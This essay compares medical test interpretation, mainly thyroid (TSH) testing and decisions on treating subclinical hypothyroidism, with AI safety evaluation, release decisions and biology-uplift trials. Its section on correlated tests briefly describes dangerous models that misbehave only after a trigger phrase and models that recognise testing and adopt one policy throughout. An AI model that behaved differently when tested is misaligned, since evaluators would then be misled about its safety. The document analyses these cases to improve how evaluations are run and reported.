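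### Ten tests with one blind spot

A developer with ten clean tests may want to multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose each test catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, so a clean result has a ratio of 0.2. Multiplying ten of these would give 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. A 10% probability that the model is dangerous would then fall to roughly 1 in 90 million.

That is correct only if the tests miss different models. Suppose instead that all ten miss the same 20% of dangerous models, perhaps because those models misbehave only after a trigger phrase that no test contains. Each test still catches the other 80%, but a dangerous model that passes one test will pass all ten. The last nine tests therefore add no information, so the combined ratio stays at 0.2 and the suspicion falls only to 2.2%.

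In practice, tests overlap in part. If b is the share of dangerous models that every test misses, and each test independently catches a share s of the rest, the combined ratio is

b + (1 − b) × (1 − s)ⁿ.

The second part soon becomes negligible, leaving only b. If the shared blind spot is just 2%, the ratio can't fall below 0.02, however many tests the developer runs.

Repeating a normal TSH test adds little evidence against central hypothyroidism. In the man with the pituitary tumour, one normal result lowers the probability from 30% to 27%, and after ten it is still close to 27%, because a failing pituitary that produces a normal TSH today will probably do so next week. His doctor would wrongly get 11% by applying the likelihood ratio of 0.88 ten times, as if the results were independent.

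Kaur gives a more general version of this argument. If a model decides whether it is being tested and then adopts one policy for the whole battery, all the results depend on that one decision, so together they can't show more about the model's safety than the decision itself does. Kaur doesn't offer this as a full proof that adaptive tests face the same limits. If a model recognised only some of the tests, the others would still be informative.

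A new test is therefore most useful when it catches what the others miss, even if it is worse on average. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries from Petri, a tool that automatically plays out long conversations with a model. The investigator's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. But it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. For another behaviour, concerning animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Running both audits, with and without the summaries, would work better than running the stronger one twice.

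### What a normal result does to worry

How much a normal result rules out is separate from how people feel about it. Doctors often order tests for unlikely diseases hoping to reassure the patient. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) combined 14 randomised trials, with 3,828 patients in total, that compared testing with not testing. Testing had no clear effect on worry about illness, general anxiety or how long symptoms lasted. It may have slightly reduced later visits to the doctor. Doctors would have to test about 16 patients with indigestion to prevent one repeat visit.

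Only three of the trials measured worry about illness. Their combined odds ratio was 0.87, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.39, so testing could have reduced the odds of worry by almost half or increased them by more than a third. Most of the trials were about indigestion or back pain, and none were about the thyroid.

A survey of people who had tested themselves seems to show the opposite. Ickenroth, Ronda and colleagues (2010), in *How do people respond to self-test results?*, asked Dutch internet users about tests they had taken without seeing a doctor first. Of the 411 with a normal result, 393 (96%) said it had reassured them at least partly, and 78% took no further action. Only 12 people in the whole survey had ever taken a thyroid self-test.

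These findings are compatible. The survey asked people whether a result had reassured them, while the trials measured whether tested patients worried less than similar untested patients. A patient may feel relieved on the day of the result but be as worried as untested patients three months later. People who choose to test themselves may also be easier to reassure than patients who see a doctor about symptoms.

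A normal result can also reassure people about things the test doesn't check. *Women’s Experience with Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing and Emotional Well-being and Satisfaction* surveyed 656 women with a normal result from a prenatal blood test that looks for certain chromosomal disorders. When asked if the result gave them enough certainty about whether their child had a disorder, 64% said this very much applied to them. Some may have had only the tested disorders in mind, but the question wasn't limited to those.

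None of this shows how institutions react to a clean safety report. Patients may have symptoms that keep them worried, while the managers who read a safety report may want to release the model. Managers could therefore be much easier to reassure than patients, or legal liability could make them harder to reassure. To find out, researchers could give reviewers the same clean result with and without its upper limit and compare their decisions.

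### Wording a clean result

In a commentary on the trials, Petrie and Sherriff, in *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*, suggest that a patient may hear "normal" as "the doctor hasn't found what is wrong yet". They advise doctors to explain before the test what it looks for and what a normal result would mean, and to offer less serious explanations for the symptoms. For the tired woman, a doctor might say afterwards:

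> Your TSH is normal, so it's very unlikely that your thyroid gland is failing. The test can't rule out a pituitary problem, but those are rare and nothing in your history suggests one. We still don't know why you're tired, so let's look at your sleep and check for anaemia.

AI developers could also decide in advance what a clean result would mean. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator for false alarms and found none in 20 cases. The paper reports this as an upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate, below the 20% tolerance chosen beforehand. It states that the result doesn't show that the evaluator never raises false alarms, or how it would do on new kinds of case.

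Most developers have some way to go. Kaur looked at nine public reports on leading models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. A fuller report of a clean test might read as follows, with invented details:

> We sent the release version of the model 520 requests for help with fraud, with its usual safeguards on, and sampled one reply to each. An automated grader found no harmful replies. In a separate check against human graders, it had missed about 5% of harmful replies. Allowing for this, and treating the requests as independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful replies to requests like these is 0.6%. Some of the requests are similar, so the true limit is somewhat higher. A model that gave harmful replies to 1 in 1,000 such requests would pass this test more often than not. As a positive control, we ran the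 test 20 times on a version trained to help with fraud in about 1 in 100 requests, and that version failed every time. We did not test repeated attempts, long conversations or languages other than English, and we draw no conclusion about other kinds of harm.

If there is room for only one line, the developer can write "0 harmful replies to 520 fraud requests (95% upper limit about 0.6%)" instead of "no harmful outputs".

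## Deciding what to do about a mild thyroid abnormality

A 50-year-old woman has a TSH of 6.5 mIU/L, above her laboratory's upper limit of 4.5, and a normal free T4. She has no clear symptoms, although she is often tired and has put on a little weight. These results mean she has subclinical hypothyroidism. Mareh (2026) reports in *Subclinical Hypothyroidism* that the condition affects roughly 5–10% of the population. Her doctor can prescribe levothyroxine, which she might take for the rest of her life, or wait and test her again.

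The high TSH could mean several things:

- Her thyroid is starting to fail, most often because of autoimmune disease.
- Her TSH has risen with age, as it does in many healthy people. This would be more likely if she were 80.
- Her personal set point is higher than most people's, and 6.5 is normal for her.
- She is recovering from an illness, when TSH can rise for a time.
- Her TSH happened to be high that day. Ambasta and colleagues note that it can vary by up to 40% between measurements without any change in the thyroid. A second reading 40% lower would be 3.9, which is normal.

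The doctor can ask about some other causes. Mareh's list includes lithium, the heart drug amiodarone, the iodine-based dye used in some scans, and earlier thyroid surgery. Obesity and untreated adrenal failure can also raise TSH, and assay interference can make a normal level look high.

If the woman's thyroid is failing, she will eventually need levothyroxine. Under most of the other explanations, the tablets would correct a test result that was harmless or would soon have returned to normal without treatment.

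### Why tiredness and weight gain settle little

Tiredness and weight gain are common in people whose thyroids work normally. *Thyroid disease awareness is associated with high rates of identifying subjects* describes visitors to a health fair who reported their symptoms from a list and had their thyroid function tested. On average, each symptom affected 31.5% of those with normal thyroid function, and the symptoms were about as common among those with hypothyroidism. People who feel unwell may be more likely to attend a health fair, which could explain why the average was lower, at 17.4%, among healthy people in an earlier study of the general population.

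Canaris, Steiner and Ridgway (1997), in *Do Traditional Symptoms of Hypothyroidism Correlate with Biochemical Disease?*, compared 76 patients newly diagnosed with overt hypothyroidism to 147 matched people without it. The patients reported 30.2% of the symptoms they were asked about, and the others reported 16.5%. A typical symptom therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If a doctor thought a patient had a 5% chance of overt hypothyroidism, one such symptom would raise that chance to about 9%.

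Recent changes in symptoms were more informative. Canaris and colleagues found a likelihood ratio of 8.7 for people who had noticed changes in seven or more symptoms. That ratio would raise the same 5% probability to 31%, though its confidence interval of 3.8 to 20.2 means the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 52%.

These ratios are for overt hypothyroidism, which the woman's normal free T4 already rules out. She wants to know whether her slightly high TSH is making her tired. Mareh describes a Danish study that compared 376 people with subclinical hypothyroidism and 7,619 people with normal thyroid function. The two groups had the same overall burden of symptoms. Among the people with subclinical hypothyroidism, those with a higher TSH did not have more symptoms. Individual symptoms were associated with age, weight, smoking and other illnesses. A symptom that is equally common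 in both groups has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probability.

Symptoms are an even poorer guide in old age. *Hypothyroid Symptoms Fail to Predict Thyroid Insufficiency in Old People* (Carlé, Pedersen and colleagues, 2016) examined how well they predict overt hypothyroidism in younger and older people. A lack of symptoms isn't very reassuring either. The American Thyroid Association notes that even people with overt hypothyroidism may have few or no symptoms, especially early on.

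### Repeating the test

The doctor's most useful first step is to measure TSH again. Ambasta and colleagues cite a study of people without symptoms who had a high TSH. At the second measurement, 62% had a normal result and only 2.9% had a very high one.

Part of this drop is regression to the mean. People selected for one high reading tend to have a lower one next time, even if their thyroid has not changed.

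Nelson cites a pooled analysis in which 60.8% of 2,335 older Europeans with subclinical hypothyroidism returned to normal within a year. Mareh's account of the same analysis adds that these people were being screened for two clinical trials and were included after a single high TSH result. The analysis also followed 361 people who received a placebo in the trials, all of whom had had at least two high results at least three months apart, and 39.9% of them still returned to normal over the next year. A second high result therefore makes a lasting problem more likely, but it is far from proof of one. People were more likely to return to normal if they had a lower TSH, a higher free T4 and no TPO antibodies.

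Younger people often recover too, though the available figure covers a longer period. *Early Initiation of Thyroid Hormone Therapy Versus Watchful Waiting or Delayed Treatment* (Gandhi, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that TSH returns to normal within five years in 60% of people with the mildest grade of subclinical hypothyroidism.

Mareh recommends repeating TSH and free T4 after two to three months and adding a TPO antibody test. The delay allows time for a temporary cause, such as recovery from an illness, to pass. Repeating the tests the next morning would account for some of the random variation but wouldn't rule out a temporary cause.

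### How likely the gland is to fail

Suppose the woman's second TSH, three months later, is 6.3. Chance and recent illness are now less likely explanations, and her doctor needs to know how often people like her go on to develop overt hypothyroidism. The two best predictors are the TSH level and TPO antibodies. Mareh reports these figures from a meta-analysis of eight studies that followed 1,859 people:

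| Group | Developed overt hypothyroidism |
|---|---|
| TSH 4.5–9.9 | 8 of 383 (2%) |
| TSH 10 or more | 28 of 68 (41%) |
| No TPO antibodies | 57 of 1,112 (5%) |
| TPO antibodies | 124 of 689 (18%) |

The first two rows come from only two studies, both of older adults followed for about two to two and a half years. The other rows come from all eight studies, some of which lasted ten years, so the two sets of rows can't be compared directly. After pooling the studies, the researchers estimated that a TSH of 10 or more multiplied the risk by about 11 (confidence interval 5 to 26) and that antibodies multiplied it by about 2.5.

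An older study had more worrying results. It followed 82 women for an average of 9.2 years and estimated how many would develop overt hypothyroidism within ten years. The estimate was 0% for women who started with a TSH of 4 to 6, 42.8% for those between 6 and 12, and 76.9% for those above 12. The woman's TSH of 6.5 would put her in the middle group.

If the risk in that group was steady, it was a little over 5% a year, or 11–14% over the follow-up period of the two studies of older adults. Those studies found 2%, so length of follow-up alone can't explain the difference. The middle group included women whose TSH was almost 12, and hers is near the bottom of that range. The study was also small, and the researchers enrolled the women between 1979 and 1999 and used an older kind of assay, so a TSH of 6.5 then may not be the same as 6.5 now. Her own risk is probably well below 42.8%, but nobody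 can say by how much.

The best-known long-term figures come from the Whickham survey, which began in the north-east of England in 1972 with 2,779 adults. Over 20 years, women who had both a raised TSH and thyroid antibodies developed overt hypothyroidism at a rate of about 4.3% a year. At a constant rate, about 20% of them would have developed it after five years, 36% after ten and 58% after 20. Gandhi and colleagues give a range of 2% to 4% a year for mild subclinical hypothyroidism, depending partly on whether antibodies are present. The rate for a woman without antibodies is likely to be towards the lower end.

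Razvi, Wild and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Thyroid Function and Autoimmunity in Older Individuals*, followed up 204 of the Whickham survivors decades later, testing them at an average age of 77 and again about eight years after that. They excluded people with known thyroid disease or overt dysfunction, so the study shows how TSH changes in older people whose thyroids seem healthy, but not how often thyroids fail in old age. Median TSH rose by 12%, from 1.94 to 2.18 mU/L, while free T4 did not change significantly.

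That small rise moved some people over the laboratory's limit. The number with subclinical hypothyroidism went from 7 at the first visit to 18 at the second, with two of the original seven returning to normal and 13 new cases. Of the new cases, 12 had not had TPO antibodies at the first visit, so autoimmune disease is an unlikely explanation for most of them.

When Razvi and colleagues recalculated the limits from the participants' own results at each visit, 2.0% of participants had subclinical hypothyroidism both times. They interpret this as support for age-specific limits, but any limit set at a group's own 97.5th percentile leaves about 2.5% of the group above it. The steady free T4 and the lack of antibodies are better evidence that the rise was harmless.

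### Whether levothyroxine helps

TRUST, the largest trial of levothyroxine for subclinical hypothyroidism, randomly assigned 737 people aged 65 or over to levothyroxine or a placebo. All had a persistently raised TSH, between 4.60 and 19.99 mIU/L, and a normal free T4. Their average TSH was 6.4, almost the same as the woman's, but their average age was 74.

Levothyroxine lowered TSH, which after a year averaged 3.63 in the levothyroxine group and 5.48 in the placebo group. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their scores for hypothyroid symptoms or tiredness, and the secondary outcomes showed no meaningful benefit.

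TSH also fell in the placebo group, by about 0.9. It fell by about 2.8 in the levothyroxine group, so roughly a third of that fall would probably have happened without treatment. A doctor who sees a patient's TSH fall to 3.6 on levothyroxine can't tell how much of the fall came from the tablets. If the patient says she feels better, the doctor can't tell how much of that came from the tablets either.

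In 2019 the medical journal *BMJ* published a Rapid Recommendation, a guideline that a panel writes in response to new evidence. NEJM Clinician reports that it drew on 21 randomised trials with a total of 2,192 non-pregnant adults. Treatment changed general quality of life by −0.11 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03) and thyroid symptoms by 0.01 (−0.12 to 0.14). Neither result is statistically significant, and the intervals exclude an average effect larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. A few patients could still benefit without changing the average much.

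A later review, *Levothyroxine for subclinical hypothyroidism in older adults* (2026), also found no evidence that the drug benefits quality of life or the heart. There is less evidence for a 50-year-old, because most trial participants were older. According to Mareh, the two main gaps are the lack of trials in younger adults and the lack of trials in people whose TSH stays at 10 or above.

Even without symptoms, she might want treatment to protect her heart. Mareh reports two large analyses that compared people at different TSH levels to people with normal thyroid function. The first covered coronary heart disease in 55,287 adults, and the second covered heart failure in 25,390. The table gives hazard ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

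| TSH, mIU/L | Coronary heart disease | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5–6.9 | 1.00 (0.86–1.18) | 1.01 (0.81–1.26) |
| 7.0–9.9 | 1.17 (0.96–1.43) | 1.65 (0.84–3.23) |
| 10–19.9 | 1.89 (1.28–2.80) | 1.86 (1.27–2.72) |

The woman is in the first row, which shows no sign of added risk. The evidence on stroke is less clear. A third analysis found no overall link between stroke and subclinical hypothyroidism, but the hazard ratio was 3.32 among people aged 18 to 49. There were few strokes in that age group, and the confidence interval runs from 1.25 to 8.80.

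These studies followed people without assigning treatment, so they can't show that lowering TSH prevents heart disease. The trials don't settle the question either. When researchers pooled two of them, with 842 older adults, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.74 with levothyroxine, but the interval of 0.41 to 1.25 is compatible with anything from a reduction of more than half to an increase of a quarter. Alwan, Hysaj and colleagues (2026) stress in *Thyroid dysfunction and cardiovascular disease* that TRUST was too small to assess these outcomes and that its results suggested a benefit. For deaths, the pooled hazard ratio was 1.28, in the direction of harm, with an even wider interval.

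### The harms of too much hormone

Too high a dose gives the patient mild hyperthyroidism. Ambasta and colleagues list atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), bone loss after menopause and cognitive problems among the possible results. Alwan and colleagues describe an analysis of five cohorts in which people with a slightly low TSH, between 0.10 and 0.44, developed atrial fibrillation at 1.68 times the normal rate. For people with a TSH below 0.10, the rate was 2.54 times normal.

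Studies of people who take levothyroxine have also linked greater exposure to the drug with harm. Among more than 180,000 older users, those with the highest cumulative exposure had 29% higher odds of atrial fibrillation than those with the lowest. Another study, of people aged 70 or over, linked higher doses to more fractures. But people on high doses may have had worse thyroid disease or poorer health to begin with, and neither study was limited to subclinical hypothyroidism.

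In the two pooled trials, where doctors adjusted the dose to keep TSH within its range, atrial fibrillation was no more common with levothyroxine than with placebo (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.32 to 1.52). Most of the danger therefore seems to come from too high a dose. Doctors can reduce it by starting older patients on 25 to 50 micrograms a day and measuring TSH again after about two months. Outside a trial, they may not always check TSH as carefully.

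A correct dose also has drawbacks. The woman would need a tablet every day and a blood test at least once a year, and she would come to think of herself as ill. Nelson reports that 6.0% of Americans take levothyroxine, which makes it the country's third most prescribed medicine, so small burdens on each patient add up.

### Why the guidelines disagree

*Quality-recommendation paradox in adult hypothyroidism guidelines* compared 15 guidelines and found that they disagreed mainly about subclinical hypothyroidism. The table lists five positions for non-pregnant adults. Four come from guidelines that Mareh summarises, including one from the European Thyroid Association (ETA) and a joint one from two American societies. The fifth is Nelson's.

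| Source | Persistent TSH of 10 or more | TSH below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* (2019) | Don't treat, up to a TSH of 20 | Don't treat |
| NICE (2019, updated 2023) | Consider levothyroxine | Consider a six-month trial, only for people under 65 with symptoms |
| ETA (2013) | Treat younger patients; over 70, consider it only for clear symptoms or high vascular risk | Consider a trial for younger people with symptoms; observe many others |
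| American societies (2012) | Generally consider levothyroxine | Decide case by case; symptoms, antibodies and heart risk favour treatment |
| Nelson (2025) | Treat above 10 | Treat if antibodies are raised |

The *BMJ* panel gives most weight to randomised trials, and it sees no reason to prescribe lifelong tablets if they don't make people feel better in those trials. It makes exceptions for women trying to become pregnant, and its advice may not apply to people with severe symptoms or to young adults, such as those aged 30 or under. Few people in TRUST had a TSH between 10 and 20, so the panel's strong recommendation goes further than the trial evidence supports in that range.

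The case for treating a TSH above 10 uses the other kind of evidence. At that level, the condition often progresses to overt hypothyroidism, and heart disease is more common. Ambasta and colleagues add that a subgroup analysis found lower mortality with treatment in people under 70. But subgroup results can easily be misleading, and the link with heart disease may have other causes. The risk of progression is a stronger argument, since many of these patients will need levothyroxine within a few years anyway.

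The argument for treating everyone with antibodies is weaker. Antibodies predict progression, but levothyroxine doesn't repair the gland, so a patient gains little by starting before she needs it. At the Whickham rate, about 20 of 100 women with antibodies and a raised TSH would develop overt hypothyroidism within five years. If all 100 started tablets at once, about 80 would take them for five years even though they wouldn't have developed overt hypothyroidism in that time without them. If they waited and had the yearly tests that NICE recommends, doctors would usually find each new case within a year.

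Mareh reaches a similar view and gives the example of a person of about 50 with antibodies, no symptoms and a persistent TSH of 7. Under Nelson's rule, this person would take levothyroxine, while Mareh considers it reasonable to observe them with closer monitoring. Mareh's scheme combines published evidence and guidelines, but nobody has tested whether patients do better under it. Gandhi and colleagues point out that no up-to-date review has compared immediate treatment with waiting across all groups of adults, and they have registered a plan for one.

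Although the five sources disagree, none clearly recommends treating the woman with a TSH of 6.5 if she has no antibodies and no troublesome symptoms. She can have another test in two or three years, or sooner if she feels worse. If she has antibodies, the case for waiting is still stronger than the case for treatment, but she should be tested every year. A TSH that climbs towards 10 or a falling free T4 would be a good reason to reconsider.

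If her tiredness becomes a real problem, NICE would allow a six-month trial of levothyroxine. Her doctor should stop the tablets if she feels no better once her TSH is normal. If she does feel better, it is harder to decide, because tiredness often passes by itself and her TSH might have fallen without treatment. She could then stop the tablets for a few months and see whether the tiredness returns. This is a weak test, since she would know that she had stopped, but it is better than taking them for decades because she improved during one trial.

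### Pregnancy

Pregnancy changes the decision because a fetus depends on its mother's thyroxine. The fetal thyroid starts to make thyroxine at 10 to 12 weeks and to release it at 17 to 19 weeks, according to *Navigating the RCOG 2025 and ATA 2026 guideline updates* (Athanasiadou, Peppa and colleagues, 2026). A shortage in the mother could therefore do the most harm early in pregnancy.

In 2017 the American Thyroid Association advised doctors to take TPO antibodies into account when deciding whether to treat subclinical hypothyroidism in pregnancy. Its 2026 guideline drops this. As Guideline Central explains, the decision now depends on when doctors find the condition. Mareh and Athanasiadou and colleagues describe the new advice as follows:

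| When doctors find it | Advice |
|---|---|
| Before conception | Postpone trying for a baby if feasible and repeat the test after four to six weeks; if TSH is still high, consider a low dose |
| First trimester, mild | Repeat the test within three weeks, then consider levothyroxine after discussing it with the woman |
| After the first trimester, mild | Don't offer levothyroxine routinely; measure TSH again after four to six weeks |
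| Any stage of pregnancy, TSH above 10 | Treat |

The cutoff is at the end of the first trimester because treatment begun later has not helped. Ambasta and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of three randomised trials that found no benefit for the pregnancy, the newborn or the child's later IQ. Those results leave open whether earlier treatment would help, which is presumably why the guideline allows it without requiring it. Gandhi and colleagues cite some reviews that found fewer premature births and lost pregnancies with treatment, and others that found no change. The American Thyroid Association's *New ATA Guidelines for Thyroid Disease in Preconception, Pregnancy, and Postpartum* (2026) acknowledges that some of the evidence is of low to moderate quality.

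HCN's *American Thyroid Association 2026 Guidelines for Thyroid Disease* now advises against levothyroxine for women who have thyroid antibodies but normal thyroid function, even if they are infertile or have had repeated miscarriages. These women have more miscarriages on average, but the guideline reports that three high-quality randomised trials of levothyroxine found no improvement in fertility or pregnancy outcomes. Doctors can instead test their thyroid function every three to six months, because 7–9% of them develop subclinical or overt hypothyroidism before or during pregnancy.

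One of the trials, TABLET, enrolled 952 women in the UK who had thyroid antibodies, normal thyroid function and a history of miscarriage or infertility. They took 50 micrograms of levothyroxine or a placebo from before conception until the end of pregnancy. The two groups did not differ significantly in live births, miscarriages or premature births. The researchers knew the main outcome for 98.7% of the women, so missing data can't explain the result.

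*The TABLET trial* points out some weaknesses in the trial. The dose stayed at 50 micrograms throughout pregnancy, although guidelines advised adjusting it. Laboratories also used 22 different analysers to measure antibodies and counted borderline results as positive, so some of the women may not have had the condition the trial was designed to treat. Another trial, POSTAL, tested levothyroxine in women with antibodies who were having in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Maraka, O'Keeffe and Singh Ospina (2018), in *Effect of Levothyroxine on Miscarriage among Women with Normal Thyroid Function*, discuss its results and estimate that up to 14% of women of reproductive age have thyroid antibodies, so treating them all would affect many people.

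People interpret the trials differently. *Levothyroxine in euthyroid pregnant women with thyroid peroxidase antibody* pooled eight trials with 1,645 women and found 22% fewer miscarriages with levothyroxine, but the confidence interval included a reduction as small as 2%. Live births did not increase significantly overall. They rose by 21% among women with repeated miscarriages, but the evidence that these women respond differently is borderline (p = 0.048). Some of the trials also compared levothyroxine with no treatment instead of a placebo. These results are a reason to run a larger trial in women with repeated miscarriages before deciding whether to treat them all.

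None of these trials directly tested the guideline's change for subclinical hypothyroidism, because the women in them had normal TSH levels. The trials show only that antibodies alone are not a sufficient reason to treat. Antibodies might still help identify which women with a high TSH would benefit from early treatment.

Doctors may be slow to change their practice. Athanasiadou and colleagues say that doctors commonly prescribe levothyroxine even for mild subclinical hypothyroidism in pregnancy, hoping to do as much good as possible. The *Quality-recommendation paradox* comparison also notes that a 2024 guideline from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine set a lower treatment threshold for infertile women, at a TSH of 2.5 to 4.0, which most laboratories would report as normal. The new guidelines advise women who start levothyroxine during pregnancy to try stopping after the birth.

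## Deciding what to do about a warning sign in an AI model

A developer sometimes faces a decision like the one about the woman with a TSH of 6.5. Suppose a new model scores above the developer's level of concern on a written virology test, stays below it on every other test, and has caused no known harm. The high score may mean the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or only that it is good at written tests.

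The lack of known harm is weak evidence before release, because so few people have used the model. If 1,000 outside testers had used it and none had caused harm, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of users who cause harm, or 30,000 in every 10 million. The testers are also unlikely to include anyone who wants to build a weapon.

### Expert scores and laboratory skill

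The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice virology questions with images. Experts average 0.221, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

Making a virus also takes practical skill, such as keeping cells alive and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether language models help novices with this kind of work.

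Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

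The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

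Other results suggest a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

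The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An expert's score on a written test poorly predicted how much a model would help a beginner in the lab.

### Why the trial does not clear later models

The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculated that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Tripling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. If a trial of a useless model would find no significant difference 95% of the time, then finding none has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 for a doubling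 compared with no effect (0.64 ÷ 0.95), and 0.28 for a tripling.

The models were also older, since most participants' sessions took place before GPT-5 came out. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back, and people may have become better at using models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what models could do with better tools.

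Some features of the trial, such as the fully equipped laboratory and supplied materials, could have made the work easier than a real weapons project. But the trial provides little evidence about what a model would add for a well-funded team with trained scientists, who could spot its errors and work around them.

### Five ways to respond

The easiest response is to repeat the test, which makes sense when the result is close to the limit. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one long virology task, and Anthropic's level of concern starts just above 0.80. Repeating the multiple-choice test would be pointless, because chance could hardly explain a score of 0.58 when the limit is 0.221.

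Repeating a test on a model only averages out chance, because a model has no illness to recover from, as a patient with a high TSH might. The developer can therefore repeat the test the same day, and should average all the runs instead of stopping at the first good one. A model with a 50% chance of passing each run will pass at least one run in three 87.5% of the time.

A more specific test is better when the score is clearly high but its meaning is unclear, just as free T4 helps explain a high TSH. For biology, that could be a laboratory trial or an exercise in which experts try to plan an attack with the model's help. In Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.1, the biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. Such exercises are slow and expensive, and experts can disagree. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a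 knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

The developer should also ask how reliable the reassuring tests are. Mythos 5.1 did poorly on a test of whether it could evade the checks that companies run on DNA orders. But Anthropic plans to drop that test because its grading may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not.

Restricting use works well when the danger is confined to one subject. Anthropic released Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a classifier detected these requests and sent them to a less capable model. People could use Fable 5 for other work straight away.

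Delay makes sense when the safeguards aren't ready or the problem affects everything the model does, but it is useful only if the developer does something with the time. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities in its coming Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also describes a two-week pause in some training after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI delayed some larger training runs longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August after meeting the new requirements.

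Releasing the model and monitoring it gives users the benefits immediately and lets the developer see how people use it. This is reasonable when any harm would be small, easy to notice and reversible. A developer can reduce the risk by starting with a small group. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

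### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

To choose between these responses, a developer has to compare two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of missing the danger, and F the cost of acting against a harmless model. Acting makes sense when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

or, equivalently, when p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + M/F). This is Kaur's rule for releasing a model, rearranged.

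The table uses invented costs, with a miss costing 1,000 units.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost ratio (M ÷ F) | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block biology requests | 10 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Hold back the whole model | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |

Suppose the developer thought there was a 2% chance that the model was dangerous before the written test. If 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would score as well as an expert, a score that high has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises the chance to about 3%. The developer should block biology requests and release the model for other uses.

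In this example, the test made no difference to the decision. A 2% chance was already enough to justify the block, and 3% is still too low to justify holding back the whole model. Another test is worth running only if a possible result would change the developer's decision. For example, if "dangerous" meant tripling a novice's odds of success, a laboratory trial of the new model with the same statistical power as Hong and colleagues' trial could lower the chance from 3% to 0.9%, just below the level that justifies the block.

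The table assumes that each response prevents all the harm. If attackers could get round the block a tenth of the time, a miss would still cause 100 units of harm with the block in place. Holding back the whole model as well would then make sense only if the chance of danger were above about 50%.

The answer changes for a catastrophe. If a miss did a million units of harm, the same leaky block would still leave 100,000 units, and holding back the model would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. The developer's answer depends heavily on M, and nobody has a reliable figure for the harm a catastrophe would do or the chance that a model would help cause one. The rule is still useful because people who disagree must say whether they disagree about the probability, the harm from a miss or the harm from a false alarm.

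### How Anthropic decided on biology

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Its main argument is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic had listed those weaknesses as a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

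The company nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This was sensible, because the verdict on CB-2 had become harder to reach. Anthropic had called it "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models in the Mythos 5 system card. The company thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

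The argument from weaknesses is weaker when the model's users have some expertise. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, so a team with reasonable expertise might get much more out of it than a novice would, even without a world-leading specialist.

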